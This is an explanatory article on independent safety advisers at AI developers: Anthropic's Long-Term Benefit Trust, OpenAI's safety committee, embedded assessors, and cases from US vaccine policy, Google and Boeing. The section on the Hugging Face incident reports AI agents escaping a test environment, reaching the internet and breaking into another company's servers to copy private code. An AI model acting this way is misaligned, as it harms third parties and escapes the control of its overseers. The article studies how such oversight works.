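# Independent safety advisers inside AI developers and whether they have real influence

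## What safety advisers do and how their influence can be measured

A safety adviser is a person or body that judges the safety of an organisation's decisions without running the activity in question. Governments have long used such advisers in nuclear power, public health and transport. By late 2026 some leading AI developers had them too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, that oversees the safety of its models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Both companies have also let researchers from other organisations examine their internal systems.

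An adviser's influence is the difference between what an organisation decided and what it would have decided without the adviser. An organisation that appoints an adviser may still decide exactly as it would have alone. Safety advisers are difficult to judge mainly because nobody can observe what the organisation would have decided without them.

### Advisers, regulators, auditors and managers

An adviser can usually only make recommendations, whereas a regulator has the state's authority to refuse a licence, impose a fine or order a plant to shut. An organisation must obey a regulator's decision or challenge it in court.

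An auditor checks whether an organisation met a standard set by someone else, and reports the result. Illinois's law SB 315 now requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A safety adviser may go further than an auditor and ask whether the rules are good enough, or whether a plan that satisfies all of them is still dangerous.

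A line manager runs the activity and is responsible for its deadlines and budget. Holding back a product for safety reasons makes the manager miss targets, but an adviser who recommends the delay has no such targets to miss. Organisations have advisers partly for that reason, but it also leads managers to discount their advice, since the adviser doesn't have to deal with the effects of too much caution.

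Some bodies do not fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group does an adviser's work, but it is part of the company whose plans it judges. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, the group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. The Safety and Security Committee has more power than an adviser usually does. It can require OpenAI to halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. The power of safety advisers therefore varies a good deal.

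### Four forms of adviser

A legislature establishes a statutory committee by law and specifies what it must review, so the officials it advises cannot abolish it or skip inconvenient reviews. In 1957, the US Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory committee to examine the safety of proposed nuclear reactors for the federal agency that licenses them. The closest counterpart in AI is the scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act, which also advises the regulator and sits outside the companies.

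A company's outside panel consists of experts who work elsewhere. The company invites them, sets the panel's remit and can dissolve it. Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, following protests over two members. A panel can bring in knowledge that the staff lack, and its members risk little by speaking frankly, but the company decides how much standing the panel has.

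The board committee is made up of company directors, who can replace the chief executive. This gives managers a reason to listen to them that they don't have with an invited professor. But directors usually serve part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they oversee.

The fourth form is a person who works inside the organisation but answers to someone else. Charnock and colleagues point to on-site assessment in industries including nuclear power, banking and meat production. The equivalent in AI is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works within a developer and has access to some of its internal systems, records and staff. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor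 its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own).

Earlier outside evaluators had mostly tested models without inside access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial exception. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information for the report, and they approved which of that information it could disclose.

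### The Hugging Face incident

Interest in embedded assessors grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, the models escaped their closed environment and reached the internet. They gained access to Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026), and copied four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that nobody there knew about it for several days. According to Not For Private Gain, the company took about a week to recognise its own models as the intruders, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. *OpenAI had warnings before its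 agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports from the company's own investigation that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, after which the staff on call decided not to stop the test. The intrusion "remains the most severe activity of this kind" that the company has identified from its models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. After the incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, on 12 September according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations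 on 16 November. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot far narrower than the pledge.

### Advisers at six AI developers in late 2026

| Company and body | Form | Who appoints it | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Board committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company | Can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release |
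| OpenAI: pilot assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Embedded assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each organisation | To examine agreed areas and publish findings |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Separate trust with its own class of shares | The sitting trustees | Elects and removes some of the directors |
| Anthropic: outside evaluators, METR being the first | Embedded assessors | Anthropic, by agreement | To examine and report |
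| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council | Internal councils; no independent body publicly known | The company | To recommend whether a project should go ahead, and on what conditions |
| Meta: Oversight Board | Outside panel; no independent body for AI models publicly known | Trustees whom Meta appoints | Binding rulings on posts on Facebook and Instagram, none on the release of AI models |
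| Microsoft: Aether Committee | Internal committee; no independent body publicly known | The company | To advise the leadership |
| xAI | No independent body publicly known | – | – |

Only two of these bodies can bind a company on the safety of its models. OpenAI's committee can do so directly, and Anthropic's trust can do so indirectly, through the directors it chooses. Meta's board is independent and its rulings are binding, but they concern what users post. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessment, as Charnock and colleagues note, but this falls well short of letting an assessor in.

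### Agreement rate and objection success rate

The agreement rate, the share of all advice that matches the final decision, is the simplest measure of an adviser's influence, but it is misleading.

A high agreement rate can overstate an adviser's influence, because it includes cases where the adviser and the company already wanted the same thing. Suppose an adviser reviews 100 proposals in a year, clears 90 and objects to 10. The company goes ahead with all 90, and with 6 of the 10 despite the objections. Advice and decision match in 94 cases, so the agreement rate is 94%. But the objection success rate, meaning the share of an adviser's objections after which the company changed, delayed or dropped its decision, is only 40%.

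A little algebra shows why the two figures lie so far apart. Let *q* be the share of proposals to which the adviser objects and *s* the objection success rate. If the company goes ahead with everything the adviser clears, then

agreement rate = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *s*

With *q* at 0.1, this comes to 0.9 + 0.1*s*. A company that yielded to every objection would score 100%, but one that ignored them all would still score 90% because of the routine approvals.

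The agreement rate also makes strict advisers look weak. Suppose the adviser objects to 50 of the 100 proposals and succeeds in 40% of those cases, as before. Agreement falls to 70%, even though the adviser has altered 20 decisions instead of 4. An adviser who approved every proposal would score 100% without altering any decisions.

The objection success rate is the better measure because it counts only disputed cases, but it can also mislead. With ten objections in a year, a single case changes the rate by ten percentage points. An adviser can raise it by objecting only when managers are already wavering. A week's delay counts as much as a cancelled product. The rate also includes every change that followed an objection, whether or not the objection caused it. If managers had already planned to drop one of the four proposals because it cost too much, the adviser influenced only three decisions.

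A count of formal objections would miss some of the ways safety advisers intervene. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's committee, testified in May 2026 to two formal requests for delay and to many other occasions when questions or requests for more data held up a model.

### What the counts leave out

Staff who know that a review is coming repair weak proposals before submitting them, or quietly withdraw them. Suppose that in the example the company's staff had thought of 108 proposals, 30 of them weak. They repair 12 of the weak ones, withdraw 8 and submit the other 10 unchanged. The adviser then sees 100 proposals, clears 90 and objects to 10, and the company gives way on 4. Both rates are the same as before, 94% and 40%, but the adviser's presence has changed 24 of the 30 weak proposals, 20 of them before the review began.

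If staff take an adviser seriously, they may fix problems before submitting a proposal, which leaves the adviser almost nothing to object to. On paper, that adviser would look the same as an ignored adviser who has given up objecting. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to compare early drafts with the versions staff submitted and ask staff why they made the changes. The evaluator would need to treat the answers with some scepticism, because staff may have been thinking of a regulator or the newspapers. Some changes also improve only the wording, once staff have learned which phrases get a proposal approved.

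The objection success rate also omits decisions that advisers never see, which makes them look more influential than they are. Managers commonly decide which questions an adviser receives. A company could send its panel a hundred small matters and accept every objection, for a success rate of 100%, without consulting the panel on the one decision that carried most of the danger.

OpenAI's dealings with outside assessors are an example of managers deciding what gets assessed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas it wants assessors to work on and seven principles it wants them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before they publish. When the November pilot began, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their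 access". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A developer can limit the scope of an assessment in good faith, since a handful of assessors cannot examine everything. Even Charnock and colleagues, who favour much more access than OpenAI has given, would begin with three areas: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether the models behave as intended. It matters more who can widen the scope once the work has started. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give assessors any further information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers tell them that reason. Assessors could then follow up on unexpected findings.

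Developers can make important safety decisions without consulting an adviser. After the alert on 27 June, in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the test could continue. This may have been the most important safety decision OpenAI made that summer, and there is no public evidence that any independent adviser had a say in it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures. If nobody had, even a complete record of advice given and followed would not include the decision.

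A fairer record would start from the decisions rather than the advice. The company and its adviser would agree in advance which kinds of decision matter, such as releasing a new model or resuming a test after a security alert. They would then note how many of these decisions reached the adviser, at what stage, and with what result. No AI developer is publicly known to keep such a record. Outsiders cannot calculate even the simple rates for the bodies in the table, because the companies do not publish how many proposals their advisers saw or how many objections those advisers raised. Outsiders can, however, examine how a company has set up its adviser.

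### A starting point from 2023

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, made an early attempt to sort these arrangements. By an ethics board they mean a group that advises and monitors a company's directors on ethical questions, and they were chiefly interested in whether it could reduce the risks that AI poses to society. They set out five choices that a company has to make:

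- Responsibilities. A board might advise the leadership, oversee how the company develops and releases models, interpret its ethical principles, take measures against extreme risks, or select members of the board of directors.
- Legal structure. The board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity with a contract. The authors expect a separate entity to be more independent, and its contract can bind the company.
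- Membership. The company must settle who sits on the board and what expertise they need.
- Decision-making. The board needs a way to reach decisions, and the company has to say whether those decisions are binding.
- Resources. The board needs the means to do its work.

The authors are cautious about a board that only advises, because it usually cannot force the directors to act. They expect advice to reduce risk more readily if the board can speak directly to the directors, ideally to a committee responsible for risk, and if the directors understand the subject and are able and willing to act. On this view, an adviser's influence depends in good part on the people who receive the advice, so it may have little effect if the directors do not care, even if the company gets all five choices right.

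The list dates from April 2023, almost three years before METR's first embedded assessment, and it suits a standing board better than a visiting researcher. None of its five headings covers publicity or a duty on the company to respond to what it is told. Charnock and colleagues, writing after the Hugging Face incident, raise seven questions about embedded assessment: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms, public disclosure and escalation. The last is where an assessor can take a serious concern that the developer has not dealt with. Their options, in order, are no procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, the board of directors, and a government body. They recommend the employee and the board for now. As the practice matures, they would add the government for serious concerns that the company's own governance has failed to address.

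## Who appoints advisers and who can remove them

Whoever appoints a safety adviser can influence the advice without discussing it, by deciding who gets the post, for how long, and often whether the post continues to exist. Most AI companies hold all of these powers over their own advisers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main attempt to reverse this arrangement, since the advisers there choose most of the company's board.

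### From selection to abolition

Control over advisers starts with choosing them, because an appointer who has read the candidates' published work can usually guess how they will judge a proposal. Suppose one in three qualified experts would object to a project, and a company draws a panel of five from them at random. The chance that at least three of the five object is about 21%. If the company quietly passes over some known sceptics, so that only one in six of the remaining candidates would object, the chance falls below 4%, even though every panel member still gives an honest opinion without pressure.

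Shorter terms let an appointer change a panel's balance faster. If 17 members serve overlapping four-year terms, about four seats open each year, and a new appointer needs a little over two years to name a majority. With one-year terms, the appointer could replace the whole panel in a year.

An adviser who hopes for a second term has a reason to stay in favor with whoever grants it, and that reason gets stronger as the first term runs out. The European Central Bank addresses this by giving members of its executive board a single eight-year term, but it then loses them when they have the most experience.

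Other safeguards don't protect an adviser whom the appointer can dismiss at will. Some laws therefore allow dismissal only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty, and the appointer may have to prove that cause in court.

Whoever appoints an advisory body's members may also be able to abolish it. Abolition attracts attention, so leaving seats empty can be an easier way to weaken the body. Vacancies reduce the expertise and time it has for its work, and they don't require anyone to announce a decision.

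### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines people should receive and at what age. Federal law ties much of the insurance cover for vaccines to the committee's advice, which gives that advice unusual weight. The health secretary appoints the members, normally for overlapping four-year terms.

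On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members at once. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and said that only a clean sweep would restore public confidence. He also noted that the previous administration had appointed every member, most of them in its last year, and that without dismissals the new administration could not have named a majority until 2028. The overlapping terms were meant to slow changes in membership, but they did not prevent the secretary from dismissing everyone.

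Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements. They included Robert Malone, a prominent critic of the Covid-19 vaccines, and Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician who had campaigned against lockdowns. One of the eight withdrew before the first meeting, and Kennedy added more members in September.

The advice soon changed. In June the new committee recommended against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that earlier reviews had found safe. In September it left Covid-19 vaccination to individual choice and advised against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In December it voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby whose mother had tested negative. The three who voted against that change were also Kennedy's appointees, so careful selection had not removed all dissent.

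The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of US federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". This standard is hard for judges to apply. In a 1989 case about a food-safety committee, the judges of a federal appeals court disagreed on whether courts could apply it at all. The requirement did not prevent the dismissals in 2025.

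The balance requirement did give opponents grounds to sue. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued the government, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian Murphy, found that the new committee probably violated the requirement. He suspended the appointments of 13 members and the new committee's votes. The ruling was preliminary, and the health department said it expected a higher court to overturn it. The ruling did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. The requirement was therefore useful mainly as a remedy, and it worked slowly. Nine months passed between the dismissals and the ruling, and the new members had been rewriting vaccine advice for most of that time.

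Murphy's ruling also suspended the CDC's January 2026 decision to recommend vaccinating all children against 11 diseases instead of 17. Officials had made that change without a vote by the committee, even though the secretary had chosen its members.

An appointer can get the advice it wants, but that advice may no longer persuade anyone else. Kennedy's control of the committee led some of those who had followed its advice to stop doing so. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations, and the pediatric academy published a childhood schedule that differed from the government's.

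### Two panels that ended at Google's choice

No balance requirement applies to a company's own panel. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members and was due to meet four times in 2019. Employees protested against two of them: Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. Thousands of employees signed a petition for James's removal, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google closed the council on 4 April, after about a week and before it had met.

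The dispute was about who should sit on the council, and nobody outside Google had a recognised role in deciding that. Google could have replaced the members whom employees opposed, or defended them and let the council start work. Instead it dissolved the council, which was the easiest option because the council was not a separate legal entity and the company did not depend on it for any task.

In 2016 the health division of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. The reviewers published reports in 2017 and 2018, and in the second they asked for more clarity about the division's business model and its ties to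 Google's parent company, Alphabet.

In November 2018, five months after that report, DeepMind announced that the team behind Streams would move to Google itself. The panel ended with the move. The company said it had designed the panel for a British operation, and that the same arrangement would probably not suit a global one. There is no evidence that Google wanted to silence the reviewers. They lost their role just as the move settled the question they had raised about how far the health work would stay separate from Google. A company can therefore end a panel through an ordinary reorganisation, without a quarrel or any dismissals.

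### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, by contrast, a trust can choose some of the company's directors. Schuett and colleagues point out that shareholders choose a company's directors, so a body that is to choose them has to become a shareholder. In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of shares, called Class T, and gave it to the trust. The shares give the trust the power to elect and remove those directors, but no right to dividends or to any of the company's value.

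Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means its trustees must pursue a stated aim. Most trusts instead benefit particular people, such as somebody's children. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the five voting trustees were to elect one of the company's then five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising targets.

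Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a search that took about a year, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones to one-year terms. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced a new trustee in January that they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some influence over the choice, though no public document describes how much. The one-year terms threaten trustees' independence less than they would on a government committee, because renewal depends on fellow trustees and not on the company's managers.

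Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they do not profit if it releases a model early. In July, when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of both management and investors. But a trustee may still hope to be hired by the company, and a ban on owning shares does not address that. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Evidently no waiting period prevented the move, though nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee.

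Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Trust also receives regular safety briefings, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and approves the choice of reviewers. The 2024 version of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the board to approve any changes in consultation with the Trust. Trustees also receive advance notice of certain important steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else and transferring a majority of the shares.

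Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German translation, described the Trust's power more broadly, reporting that it can block important decisions under rules that the company had not disclosed. The certificate suggests that the Trust's power is less direct. According to loops, advance notice is meant to give the trustees time to act through the directors they have elected. For this to stop a plan, the trustees must learn of it and persuade directors to oppose it, or replace those who will not, and their directors must then outvote the rest of the board. These directors are also not the Trust's delegates, because directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' financial interests along with the company's stated purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct affects.

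### The directors the Trust has elected

The Trust elects four of the board's seven members. Its first known choices were Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed in early 2026, and then Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not say that the Trust had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred it by elimination. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic wrote that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. This fits the inference, because there are only four such directors if Liddell is one of them.

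The directors elected by the Trust lost their majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026. loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors whom the Trust had elected and three whom it had not: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, elected by the holders of preferred shares, who are mostly investors. The chief executive normally has the deciding vote in a tie. So if the board had split according to who elected whom, the vacancy would have turned a 4–3 win for the Trust's side into a tie that Dario Amodei could break in his own side's favor.

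No such split is known to have happened, and directors do not always vote with the people who appointed them. The trustees could have ended the problem at any time by filling the seat. They left it empty for at least four months, in a year when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and dealing with the aftermath of its models' break-ins at other organisations.

The Trust has also had vacant seats. Founding trustees Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, a technical AI safety researcher, left in the first year. Critics complained in 2024 that the Trust had replaced neither. Two more founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms in January 2026. By August, after Cuéllar's departure, three of the five seats were filled.

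Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, took one of the two empty seats in October. The other trustees were Bernanke; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the Trust; and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Anthropic describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but none of these four became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this criticism, which matters most for the Trust's advisory work, such as judging a risk report. Choosing capable directors requires other skills, and several trustees have long experience running institutions.

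### What changed with the share offering

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, with trading due to begin the next day. A public listing normally gives investors more power over a company's directors, but Anthropic designed its share classes to prevent that, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explains.

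| Share class | Held by | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no vote on general matters | No |
| Class F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
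| Class A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so even an investor who bought all 980 million shares could not outvote them. The founders can therefore decide the election of every director the Trust does not elect. Before the offering, holders of preferred shares could fill one seat. After it, the trustees and the founders divide control of the board, and the Trust has the larger share of the seats.

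With the listing, the independent trustees' hold over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. This status exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing.

Under the filing, once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, a hostile shareholder would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board. Overlapping terms gave the vaccine committee the same protection. Anthropic has also considered the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission could acquire the Class T share. The directors would still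 have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but this protection may be weak. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the structure leaves the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

### Who can amend or end the Trust

The oldest complaint about the Trust is that stockholders might be able to abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or cancel the Trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily because Anthropic had not published the details. The essay concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. An adviser that a large enough group of investors can abolish may be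 reluctant to block a profitable decision.

Anthropic had acknowledged from the start that the Trust's rules could be amended. Its 2023 account called the amendment provisions a failsafe, needed because the Trust was an experiment. Most changes would be made with the trustees' agreement, but a very large majority of stockholders could make changes without it, and the required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew.

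For a time, the top threshold appears to have been 85% of the voting power. That figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated check of the certificate as it stood in March 2026, which also lists an alternative route that depends on the founders' shares. An automated reading of a legal document is weak evidence, but the figure is consistent with the company's description. At 85%, any group with more than 15% of the votes could have kept the Trust in place.

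loops examined the later certificate, which Anthropic had amended in September, and found no clause that let other shareholders override the Trust. The certificate did allow the conversion of Class T shares into ordinary ones, but only with the Trust's consent and with large majorities in several other share classes. loops concluded that any means of dissolving the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Nor had the company published a separate voting agreement to which the Trust seems to be a party. loops thought it possible that this agreement binds the Trust to elect particular directors, and called on Anthropic to publish both documents.

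On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust. This makes the founders a greater concern than the outside shareholders who, the essay warns, would abolish the Trust for profit. Two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the Trust exists to check. The employees' role offers some protection, because many of them joined for the company's mission and might refuse to help remove a Trust that was defending it. But most also own shares, and a long product delay could cost them a great deal of money.

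Anthropic defends the arrangement in its filing by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It explains the provisions for losing a share class as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The second argument has some merit, because an unchangeable trust would itself be dangerous if its trustees were negligent or foolish, particularly as they choose their successors. Another safeguard, mentioned in the Harvard forum's account, allows the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders to enforce the terms of the trust. That would deal with trustees who broke the rules, without giving anyone a general power to overrule them.

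The first argument is weaker. Anthropic has little need of an independent trust under its founders if they always put the mission first, but if they might not, the design has a gap, because the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, so it may be strongest many years from now. The decisions that worry its critics could come much sooner.

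### Has the Trust changed a safety decision?

The clearest sign of the Trust's influence is the membership of Anthropic's board. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust had elected. The Trust had also chosen Hastings, the lead independent director. Trustees with no shares in the company therefore chose the people with special responsibility for overseeing safety, whereas managers chose the overseers on Google's council and DeepMind's panel.

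It is hard to identify a decision that changed because the Trust elects directors. No director it elected is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model, and the Trust is not known to have removed a director. Anthropic does not publish how its board votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether these directors have objected to anything.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic has already faced such choices. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company removed restrictions on military uses of Claude. Anthropic refused. Dario Amodei announced the refusal, but it is not publicly known what part the trustees or their directors played in it. The company may well have acted the same way without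 a trust.

The same month, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to hold back more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place first. Directors elected by the Trust were not yet a majority, but the Trust had existed for more than two years and advised the company on such questions. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have objected in private and won concessions. The policy's new wording and the company's announcements don't show which happened. It is just as unclear whether the Trust influenced Dario Amodei's pledge to host embedded assessors after the Hugging Face incident, since competitors without such a trust made similar promises.

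Even a clear majority of directors may be unable to enforce a decision it has the formal power to make. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, whose members did not answer to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees elect directors who could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei, but they would have to reckon with the same reaction from employees. Under the new share structure, those employees also have a vote that could help the founders overrule the Trust.

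## Advisers paid by the company they check

A company that cannot easily dismiss an adviser may still set the adviser's salary, decide on promotions or award the next contract. Managers seldom need to threaten anyone, because an engineer knows that the manager who writes the annual appraisal also has a delivery date to meet. Most people will still object to an obvious danger, but many safety judgements rest on thin or mixed evidence, and in those cases the wish to avoid trouble at work can determine the judgement.

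### How pay affects advice

Promotion changes advice more slowly than pay does. If managers promote the reviewers they find reasonable, after some years most senior reviewers will be people who rarely object, even if none of them ever changed an opinion for money.

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares or similar units, so a safety researcher who delays a profitable model may lose money. Until May 2024, OpenAI also told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. It withdrew the condition after journalists exposed it. According to Whistleblower Network News, US lawmakers said such agreements kept employees from telling regulators what they knew.

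An outside assessor depends on renewals instead. If a client renews a yearly contract with probability *r* each time, the assessor can expect this many further years of work:

expected further years = *r* / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.9, this comes to nine years. If a reputation for strictness lowers *r* to 0.8, the figure falls to four years, and the assessor loses more than half of its expected income from that client. A firm with thirty clients could absorb the loss, but few companies develop the most capable AI models, so an assessor who specialises in them cannot easily replace a lost client. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits.

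The best evidence on pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues let some factories continue to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of pay.

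A common fund is rarely available inside a company, so companies and legislators have tried other remedies. One is a separate reporting line, which lets someone without a deadline decide the adviser's pay, although all reporting lines in a company eventually meet, usually at the chief executive. The law can also make it an offence to punish advisers for their findings. An adviser on loan from another employer has a job to go back to. Lawsuits can compensate an adviser who has lost the job, but they are slow, and the activity the adviser objected to may continue in the meantime.

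### Boeing's delegated safety staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of that work to the manufacturer. Boeing has held a broad form of this permission, called an Organization Designation Authorization, since 2009. The company selects qualified employees, known as unit members, to act for the FAA. When a design team submits a component's drawings, calculations and test results, a unit member compares them with the regulations and decides whether the design complies. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself and supervises the rest.

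The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. The 2009 arrangement put Boeing's managers between the engineers and the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 unit members, and the FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen staff.

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An investigation by the US House transportation committee made the figures public. The survey recorded only what staff perceived, so it doesn't show how many approvals they would have refused without the pressure.

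The committee also found a case in which delegated staff kept quiet. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the MAX's new flight-control software, activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of Boeing's delegated staff knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. MCAS later contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The staff may have kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, but they may also have thought the result unimportant or assumed someone else would report it.

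### Reforms after the 737 MAX

Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each new unit member at a maker of large airliners, and it assigns its own staff to advise unit members, who can contact them directly. The Act made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with a unit member's work and extended the aviation industry's whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. Boeing also changed who managed its unit members.

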